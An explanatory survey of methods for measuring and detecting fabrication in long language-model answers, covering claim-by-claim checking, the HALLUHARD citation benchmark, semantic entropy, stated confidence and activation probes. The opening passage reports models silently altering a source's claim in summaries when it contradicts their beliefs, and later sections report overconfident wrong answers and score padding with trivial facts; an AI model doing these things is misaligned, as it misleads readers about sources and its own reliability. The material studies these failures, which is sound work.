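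Stronger models may be more likely to resist a source that contradicts their beliefs. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise matched documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with the models' beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully in about 99% of cases when it agreed and 66.7% when it did not. The gap tended to be wider in larger models within a family. A summary should not silently change the source's claim, but a model answering a question may be right to reject a false date. If it answers only "1818" again, the test can't distinguish a model that ignored the passage from one that read it and rejected the date.

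## Checking a long answer claim by claim

To check a long answer claim by claim, an evaluator breaks it into short statements, looks for evidence about each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. This shows how much of the answer is wrong, which a single verdict doesn't, and it can catch errors that the author of a rubric didn't expect.

### From an answer to a score

Language models usually do most of the work, which has six steps.

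1. Split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It came out in March 1818" becomes "The first edition of *Frankenstein* came out in March 1818."
3. Set aside anything that no evidence could settle, such as "It is the finest Gothic novel in English."
4. Look for evidence, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
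5. Decide whether the evidence supports each claim, using an entailment checker or a model judge.
6. Average the verdicts.

If the evidence supports S claims and does not support N, the result is

factual precision P = S / (S + N).

In the four-sentence *Frankenstein* answer, each sentence is one claim. A reliable history of the novel would support two of them, so P is 2/4, or 50%. The retrieved passage would also support two, but one of those is the false March date. Factual precision therefore measures truth only if the evidence is correct and reasonably complete.

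Precision also rewards brevity. "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" scores 100%, although it ignores half of the question. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, therefore added a kind of recall. Nobody can list every true statement that an answer might have included, so the evaluator picks a number K of supported claims that a reader would want. An answer that reaches K gets full recall:

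R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

For the four-sentence answer with K = 5, recall is 2/5 and F1@5 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.44. The table compares this answer with the one-sentence answer and with a longer answer that has six supported claims and two unsupported ones.

| Answer | Precision | F1@1 | F1@2 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
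| Four sentences | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Eight claims | 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The choice of K can change the ranking, since the single sentence is the best of these answers when K is 1 and the worst when K is 5. Recall is also a weaker measure here than in nugget scoring, where an assessor lists what a good answer must contain. Any K supported claims give full recall, so when K is 5, an answer could score 1.00 with five true statements about the weather near Geneva and no mention of the author.

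### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early version of the method in *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too large to judge, because a sentence in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 claims on average and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims.

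The researchers also built an automatic version, which retrieved Wikipedia passages and had a language model check each claim against them. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score. That figure compares average scores for the model being evaluated, and a checker can get the average exactly right while misjudging many individual claims, if it wrongly passes as many as it wrongly fails.

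Biographies suit this method unusually well because they consist largely of dates, places and jobs. Wei, Yang and colleagues covered a wider range of questions with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Their checker, SAFE, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results, and can search again before giving a verdict.

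SAFE matched crowd workers' verdicts on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the workers in 19. If every verdict that SAFE and the workers agreed on was correct, SAFE would be right on about 93% of the claims and the workers on about 77%. The true figures are lower if any of those shared verdicts were wrong. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the workers.

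Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argued in *VeriScore* that the earlier methods tried to check too much. An answer to an everyday question may contain advice, opinions and hypothetical cases, and a splitter that turns these into "facts" gives the checker claims it cannot verify. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. It shows the extracting model the surrounding sentences, so the extracted claims make sense alone and need no separate rewriting. The researchers tested 16 models on several kinds of writing and found that a model's score on one kind did not necessarily predict its score on another.

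Developers later used these question sets to test their own models. OpenAI reported the hallucination rates of seven models, including versions of GPT-5, without web browsing. Its results suggest that the rate can depend as much on the questions as on the model. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, from 1.1% to 9.6% on those about particular objects, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore's questions.

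All these methods make four assumptions, each of which fails in some cases: that splitting an answer into claims keeps its meaning, that an evaluator can check each claim on its own, that a search will find the evidence if it exists, and that an answer is true if all its claims are.

### How finely to split

The four-sentence answer had a precision of 2/4, or 50%, when split into four claims. But a splitter could divide the date into "The first edition came out in 1818", which is true, and "The first edition came out in March", which is false. Precision would then be 3/5. If the splitter also divided the print run into "The publisher printed copies of the first edition" and "There were 2,000 copies", precision would rise to 4/6, or 67%, without any change to the answer.

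Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that FActScore is sensitive to the method of splitting. They point out that the score counts errors the splitter may have made against the tested model. Suppose an answer correctly reports that Walter Scott had heard *Frankenstein* was by Percy Shelley. A splitter might extract "Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*", and the checker would then count a true sentence as an error. Splitting can also hide errors. If an answer exaggerates by saying that Mary Shelley rewrote the whole book for the 1831 edition, and the splitter extracts only the claim that she rewrote the book, a checker is more likely to accept it.

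Short claims are easier to check, but checking more of them creates more chances for error. Suppose a checker judges 80% of whole sentences correctly. If each sentence splits into four claims, and errors on them are independent, the checker must judge nearly 95% of the claims correctly to get all four right in 80% of sentences. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) describe this as a trade-off between the accuracy gained from simpler claims and the errors that splitting introduces.

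Using one splitter for every model makes a comparison fairer, but some unfairness remains because models differ in how densely they write. Using one splitter within a study also doesn't make its scores comparable with those from a study that split answers differently.

### Claims that need their context

Rewriting a claim to stand alone is difficult because the rewriter can add too little context or too much. "She was 20 when it came out" needs at least a name and a title. If the rewriter adds more, as in "Mary Shelley, whose husband had already drowned, was 20 when *Frankenstein* came out", the claim can fail the check because of a detail that was never in the answer. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue in *Molecular Facts* that a claim should carry only as much context as it needs to be unambiguous.

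Even when every claim in an answer is well-formed and true on its own, the answer as a whole can be false. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied biographies that combine facts about different people with the same name. A checker can find a page to support each claim and so approve a biography that describes no real person. To catch this, the checker must first identify the person each claim is about, then confirm that all the claims are about the same person.

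Computer code is a more extreme case. A line in a program may call a function defined a few lines earlier in the same answer. A checker that searches the web for that call alone will find nothing and may conclude that the model invented the function. Fan and colleagues met this problem while building HALLUHARD, their test of long conversations, so for coding questions they showed the judge the whole response instead of separate claims.

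### Evidence that a search misses

A checker that finds no evidence for a claim usually marks it as unsupported, so a true but obscure claim can get the same label as an invented one. Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true on every subject, and the checker never supports a false one. If the search finds evidence for 95% of the true claims about famous books but only 70% of those about obscure books, the reported precision will be about 86% for the famous books and 63% for the obscure ones. The difference comes entirely from the search. Min and colleagues found lower precision in biographies of less well-known people. Models probably know less about these people, but their shorter Wikipedia pages could also explain part of the drop.

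Even when SAFE finds the right document, it may miss the detail it needs, because it reads the short extracts that a search engine returns. These often cover a paper's title and main result but not its details. Fan and colleagues suspect that models have a similar problem in training. Paper titles and function names recur across the web, while a paper's finer points or a function's exact behaviour may appear only in the full text.

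### Padding with trivial facts

Factual precision gives every claim the same weight, so adding statements that nobody would dispute can raise a model's score. Suppose the four-sentence answer also states that *Frankenstein* is a novel, that it is in English, that Mary Shelley was a writer, and three similar facts. Its precision rises from 2/4 to 8/10, even though the March date and the invented print run are still there. F1@5 doubles from 0.44 to 0.89 because the extra claims also raise recall.

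Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a filter against this in *Core*. Before scoring, it selects claims that don't repeat one another and favours those that carry more information. This removes "*Frankenstein* is a novel", so padding raises the score less. However, the most predictable claim in an answer may be the one the user asked for. Anyone who knows the subject could guess "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*", and a filter that gives this claim less weight would undervalue half of the answer to the question.

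Fan and colleagues handle differences in length by drawing five random claims from each response. They argue that this keeps models comparable when some write fewer and less informative claims. Sampling stops long responses from counting more than short ones, but a random sample has, on average, the same precision as the full response, so a response full of safe statements still scores well. Preventing that requires measuring how useful the claims are.

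### True statements that mislead

An answer can also deceive a reader without a single false claim, as in this example:

> In 1818, Walter Scott repeated a report that Percy Shelley had written *Frankenstein*. Mary Shelley rewrote much of the book for the 1831 edition.

Both sentences are true, but a reader would probably conclude that Percy wrote the novel and Mary revised it.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether checkers notice texts that mislead by changing the order of events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a text puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event is real.

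Their test, MontageLie, starts from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, each paired with the text that it summarises. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new story from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as the next thing that happened. The researchers controlled the difficulty through the share of pairs of events that ended up in reverse order:

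D = (pairs in reverse order) / [n(n − 1)/2],

where n is the number of events. D was 80–90% at the easiest of four levels and 5–15% at the hardest. Human reviewers checked 200 of the altered stories and found that almost all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

The table shows how well four checkers tell true summaries from altered ones, measured by AUROC. FActScore and DoveScore, which is Zheng and colleagues' own method, both used GPT-4o-mini.

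| Checker | What it judges | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claims | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| DoveScore | Claims and their order | 0.65 | 0.58 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as one would expect of a method that discards the order of events. The same model did better when it read the whole text.

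DoveScore separates events, which have a place in time, from descriptions, which don't. It checks both kinds of claim and compares the order of the events in the text with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × B.

E is the share of events that the source supports, B is the share of descriptions that it supports, O is one minus the share of event pairs in reverse order, and α is the share of all claims that are events. Suppose a text has four events and two descriptions, all supported, but two neighbouring events are swapped. One of the six event pairs is then reversed, so O is 0.83 and the score is (4/6) × 0.83 + 2/6, or 0.89. A single swap can reverse the blame in a story but lower the score by only 0.11, which may be why DoveScore did poorly at the hardest level.

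Putting events in the wrong order is also only one way to mislead. The two sentences about Scott and Mary Shelley are in the right order, so DoveScore would give them a perfect score, but they mislead by omitting that the report was wrong.

These results are better evidence about claim-by-claim checking than about how well current models could detect such texts. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. Among the Qwen-3 models that read the whole text, AUROC rose from 0.51 for the smallest to 0.63 for the largest, so stronger models might do considerably better. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that stories written by a language model may differ from the misleading texts that people write. The model presented each event as the next one to happen, so some stories may state a false order outright. Claim-by-claim checking could catch these if the splitter kept words such as "then" and "afterwards".

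### HALLUHARD

HALLUHARD, released by Fan and colleagues in February 2026, applies claim-by-claim checking to conversations in which the model must cite its sources. The test has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. In one coding question, the model must name five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping computers synchronised. After each of the first two answers, a language model writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation so far, so every conversation has three turns.

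To limit costs, the main results use all 200 coding questions but only 100 from each of the other subjects. With three answers per conversation and five claims per answer, each of those other subjects has up to 1,500 claims.

The judge can search the web in up to five rounds for each claim. Unlike SAFE, it can also open the pages and PDFs it finds. A program then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total. GPT-5-mini uses them to judge separately whether the cited work exists and matches the details in the citation, and whether it supports what the answer attributes to it. A claim is faulty if it fails either test, and partial support counts as failure. A citation to a real legal case fails if the year or page number is wrong. The judge does not count admissions of uncertainty as faults.

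A claim that is faulty in this sense may still be true. The rates below measure how often citations fail to support the claims they accompany, and they are usually higher than the rates of false claims.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2, thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
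| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate of the 17 configurations tested, and GPT-5-nano had the highest, at 85.1%. Search helped most in research and medicine, but with search Claude's rate rose slightly in coding and GPT-5.2's rose slightly in law.

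The averages combine the share of claims that were faulty in law, research and medicine with the share of whole responses that were faulty in coding. A coding response counts as faulty if it contains even one bad installation step, import or function call. If every response contained ten function calls, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, 26% of responses would be faulty because of the calls alone. Claude's average of 60.0% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of its claims were faulty.

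### Real references, unsupported content

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. A claim is faulty if it fails either test, so subtracting the rate of reference failures from the overall rate gives the share of claims that correctly cite a work that doesn't support them. The last column of the table shows this share.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Only content fails |
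|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Web search cut wrong references by about four-fifths for both models. Unsupported content fell by about two-thirds for Claude and by less than a third for GPT-5.2. Search barely changed how often GPT-5.2 cited a real paper for something the paper doesn't support (last column).

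One likely cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. They could find a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, but had to write about its contents without reading them. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this explains the difference between the two models. If so, Claude's lower rate may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, and a researcher who wants primary sources would benefit less from it.

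### Later turns and more reasoning

In law, research and medicine, the rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the input. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, so outright repetition probably explains little of its increase. Follow-up questions may also be harder, because they ask for more detail. In coding, the rates fell as conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

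Models that reason before answering generally had lower rates than versions that don't, although DeepSeek's two models were about equal. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. With more reasoning, both models made more claims and gave more references in their answers, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

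### Testing the HALLUHARD judge

Fan and colleagues tested three automatic judges against the labels that two postgraduates had agreed on. The postgraduates had spent around ten hours labelling about 120 claims, all from ten responses to research questions.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD's judge with the people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
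| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges were good at deciding whether a reference was real. On content, HALLUHARD's judge did best, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search. Its six-point lead over SAFE fits the idea that reading full texts helps, but with 120 claims, that is a difference of only about seven claims. The 95% interval around 87.9% runs from roughly 82% to 94%, and it would be wider if errors cluster within responses.

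Raw agreement may also overstate how accurate the judges are. If the ten responses had been as faulty as Claude's research answers without search, a judge that rejected the content of every claim would have matched the people about 84% of the time, more often than SAFE did. Sensitivity and specificity would show whether the judges did better than such a judge.

The test still helps decide which of HALLUHARD's results to trust. Suppose the judge catches 88% of faulty claims and passes 88% of sound ones. Claude's reported rates on research questions, 84.0% without web search and 29.6% with it, would then correspond to true rates of about 95% and 23%, so the benefit of web search would be larger than reported. Gaps of two or three points between models are much less reliable, because a judge that is slightly stricter about one model's citation style could produce them.

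## Detecting fabrication without a source to check against

Checking claims one by one requires searching for evidence, which is slow and sometimes fails. Some detectors use no outside evidence and rely instead on the model that wrote the answer, using its other answers to the same question, its stated confidence, or the activity inside its network. Such detectors could warn readers of fabrication on subjects that no web page covers, and some could do so while the model is still writing.

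### The argument and its weak points

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training text probably mentioned Messi often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one the model produces may well be wrong. The argument has three premises, each open to an objection.

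1. A model that doesn't know the answer spreads its probability over many answers. But it may instead settle on one wrong answer, for example because its training texts repeated a mistake.
2. A model that knows the answer concentrates its probability on it. But a question can have many right answers, or one right answer at several levels of detail.
3. An evaluator can measure the spread. But the measurement depends on a judgment about which answers mean the same thing, and the length of the answers can distort it.

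Studies usually test whether these detectors can pick out wrong answers, because it is hard to tell whether a model made an answer up or learned it in training.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning rather than wording. Their method has three steps.

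1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting it choose words partly at random. The researchers used ten samples for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. If the question asks for the print run, "2,000" and "The publisher printed 2,000 copies" entail each other. A program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
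3. Compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of group c. It comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group, scaled so that all groups add up to 1. If the evaluator can't see those probabilities, p_c is simply the group's share of the samples.

Suppose a model gives these answers about *Frankenstein*:

| Question | Ten samples | Semantic entropy |
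|---|---|---|
| How many copies did the publisher print? | 2,000 (five times), 1,000 (three), 500 (two) | 1.03 nats |
| In which month did it first come out? | March (ten times) | 0 nats |

The first value is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), measured in nats, the units of entropy with natural logarithms. It is a useful warning, although it doesn't show that the least common answer, 500, is the right one. The second value is −1 ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers, so the detector gives no warning about the wrong month.

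Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. Ten differently worded but equivalent answers could have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if each wording counted separately, but their semantic entropy is zero because they all fall into one group.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. P(True), a method that shows the model its sampled answers and measures the probability the model assigns to its main answer being true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687, and did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions.

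For long answers, the program extracts separate claims and, for each one, writes questions that the claim could answer. The model then answers each question three more times, and the program averages the entropy over the questions for that claim. Regenerating each sentence instead would not work, because one version of a biography might mention someone's family and the next their job. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

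Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call "confabulations". For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data.

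### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues had already used repeated samples to check whole passages. SelfCheckGPT generates a passage and then N more from the same prompt. In the best version, a language model compares each sentence of the original with each new passage and decides whether the passage supports it. The score for sentence i is

S(i) = (1/N) Σ x_n,

where x_n is 0 if passage n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the verdict is unclear. If 17 of 20 new answers about *Frankenstein* don't support a print run of 2,000, that sentence scores 0.85.

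A true but rarely mentioned detail can also score badly. If only five of the 20 answers mention the anonymous title page, the sentence about it scores 0.75, because the 15 answers that leave it out don't support it. Asking separate questions about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators had found errors in 73% of the sentences. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision at different thresholds. Guessing would score 73%. SelfCheckGPT scored 93%, and the best score from GPT-3's own word probabilities was 88%. For whole passages, SelfCheckGPT's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article raised this to 0.86,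 so it is still better to use a source when one is available.

### The model's stated confidence

Another method, which takes less compute, is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers rated 80 are right.

Models still tend to overstate their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88% and that they were more overconfident on harder questions. Models without extended reasoning gave a confidence figure that was a multiple of five 91.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, whose stated confidence also followed their accuracy more closely.

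In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more, and only 9% with less than 50. A detector that flagged answers below 80 would have missed most of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

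*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

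Good calibration isn't enough to detect errors. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence may also leave out information about accuracy that is present in its internal activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated accuracy signal in those activations. The signal's direction was almost unrelated to the direction that governed stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

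Training can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy more closely. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to state the confidence estimated from its activations. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on others. However, the signal in the activations only weakly ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training made a model less confident in its wrong answers without reducing its accuracy.

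### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. A probe adds almost no cost once trained. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, which removes the need for repeated sampling. On Llama-2-7B they detected errors better than probes trained on correctness, but not as well as methods that cost ten times as much.

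In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied probes to every token (a word or part of a word) in long answers to detect false names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude 4 Sonnet created the training labels by searching the web for each detail and marking whether it found support. The probes learned to give high scores to tokens in unsupported details. A probe's score for a detail is the highest score of any token in it, because an error may lie in only a few characters, such as the last digits of a year.

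The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model itself, which can slightly change its answers.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

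The probes were not trained on questions from HealthBench or MATH, so what they learned carries over to new sets of questions, including one where the errors are in reasoning rather than in names or dates. They also worked on text by other models, with AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on the original model's text. But for probes trained only on short answers, AUROC was about 0.10 worse on long ones.

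These scores are still too low for many uses. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of sound details, the best probes caught about 70% of faulty ones. If one detail in ten is faulty, more than half of the flags would be false alarms. The researchers also made a model stop and decline to answer when the probe's score was high. Reducing errors by a meaningful amount this way also eliminated about half of the model's correct answers.

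Errors in the labels affect both the training and the test. A person agreed with Claude's label on 42 of 50 details (84%). When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details. The method can also miss false relations between real things, such as "Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*", because neither name is invented.

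Other studies found that probes transfer poorly. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports nearly random performance outside the training data for simple linear probes and more elaborate methods. The task may partly explain the difference. That study used RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied passages, where the error is usually a conflict with a passage. Obeso and colleagues looked for claims that conflict with facts about the world, and trained on a large and varied set of answers. *PARALLAX* (2026), which tests whether detectors exploit the way researchers built the benchmarks, found that methods based only on a model's outputs were also close to chance on RAGTruth.

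### Detectors graded with faulty labels

A researcher who tests a detector needs to know which answers are wrong. Many studies decided this with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice affected the results. They generated answers to three question sets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then labelled each answer twice, first as faulty if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3, and then by using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether it was correct.

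Three people assessed 200 of the answers, including many on which ROUGE and the model judge disagreed. They found faults in about 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as faulty and 74% of those that the model judge marked. Each method caught 96% of the faulty answers. ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample.

The table gives the detectors' average AUROC over the three sets of questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. EigenScore and effective rank are calculated from the model's internal activations.

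| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, model judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Semantic entropy ranked below EigenScore on both models under ROUGE, but it was the best of the four methods on both with the model judge's labels. Perplexity and semantic entropy improved slightly on Llama, although the paper's conclusion describes steep drops for every method.

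The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is the difference divided by the new score. The drop is 31% of the old score, but because guessing scores 0.5, the detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Length explains some of the inflated scores. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were correct, so a detector that gives long answers high scores would seem to find errors. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Repeating the sentences in the answers, which added no information, raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

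Length was also a fairly good detector under the model judge's labels. With five example answers in the prompt, semantic entropy averaged 0.773 on Llama and 0.732 on Mistral. The average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.721 and 0.713, and variation in their length scored 0.751 and 0.610. Semantic entropy scored higher than both length measures on each model, though sometimes only slightly. Wrong answers tended to be longer, but part of the length effect may come from refusals, which the labels counted as hallucinations and which are usually longer than a name or a date.

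### Falsehoods that look like knowledge

These detectors miss a false answer if the model produces it in the same way as a true one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago. The model has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago, which also helps it answer correctly that he studied there.

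In one study, researchers asked two small open models about 12,293 facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the network's use of the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They counted the error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On Llama-3-8B, detectors separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. The researchers conclude that internal activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

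Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, making up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. Other errors made up 34% of answers about the most popular subjects, so nearly three in ten wrong answers about them were of the kind that detectors often miss. Naming Percy Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein* could easily be such an error, since his name often appears near the novel's title.

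Sampling has a similar weakness, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly and with high probability (*When the Wrong Key Wins*, 2026). In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) tested detectors on such cases by sampling five answers to each question and keeping the questions on which the answers largely agreed. The AUROC of semantic entropy on these questions ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across two Llama models and three question sets.

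Their own detector adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question. It then compares the gradient g, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make the answer more probable, with the gradient g′ after the noise:

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)).

They expect this noise to disrupt an error memorised from a few texts more than a fact learned from many contexts. AUROC rose to between 0.70 and 0.78, although in one of the six comparisons a simpler version of semantic entropy was almost as good. These results should be treated with some caution because the researchers labelled the answers with BERTScore, which Janiak and colleagues found to be another poor substitute for judgments of correctness.

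The method also needs access to the model's parameters. It may flag true facts that appeared in only a few texts, such as the real print run of 500, and would probably miss a falsehood that many texts repeat. If modern editions often date *Frankenstein* to March, the wrong month would look like a well-learned fact.

### Errors that remain after rephrasing

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods of detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each question in up to 30 different wordings, with several instructions and settings. They classed the original error as recoverable if any version produced the right answer, and as persistent if every version gave a confident wrong answer. They call persistent errors "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.

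Including an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced persistent errors from 36% to 4% of all wrong answers, because the models expressed uncertainty on many of those questions. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the persistent errors that remained, compared with 34% without the instruction. Results varied widely. Detectors that used internal activations caught persistent errors best, while those that relied on the models' expressions of uncertainty did worst.

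The reported rates imply that the detectors in this test missed about 35 of every 100 wrong answers. Only two of those 35 were persistent errors, and about 23 were errors that the model could correct if someone rephrased the question. The detectors also gave their highest average scores to answers that already expressed uncertainty, where readers least need a warning.

### Questions with many right answers

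Spread can also cause false alarms. If a user asks for the name of a character in *Frankenstein*, ten sampled answers could give ten different names, all correct, and semantic entropy would reach its maximum for ten samples, 2.30 nats. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from variety that the question allows.

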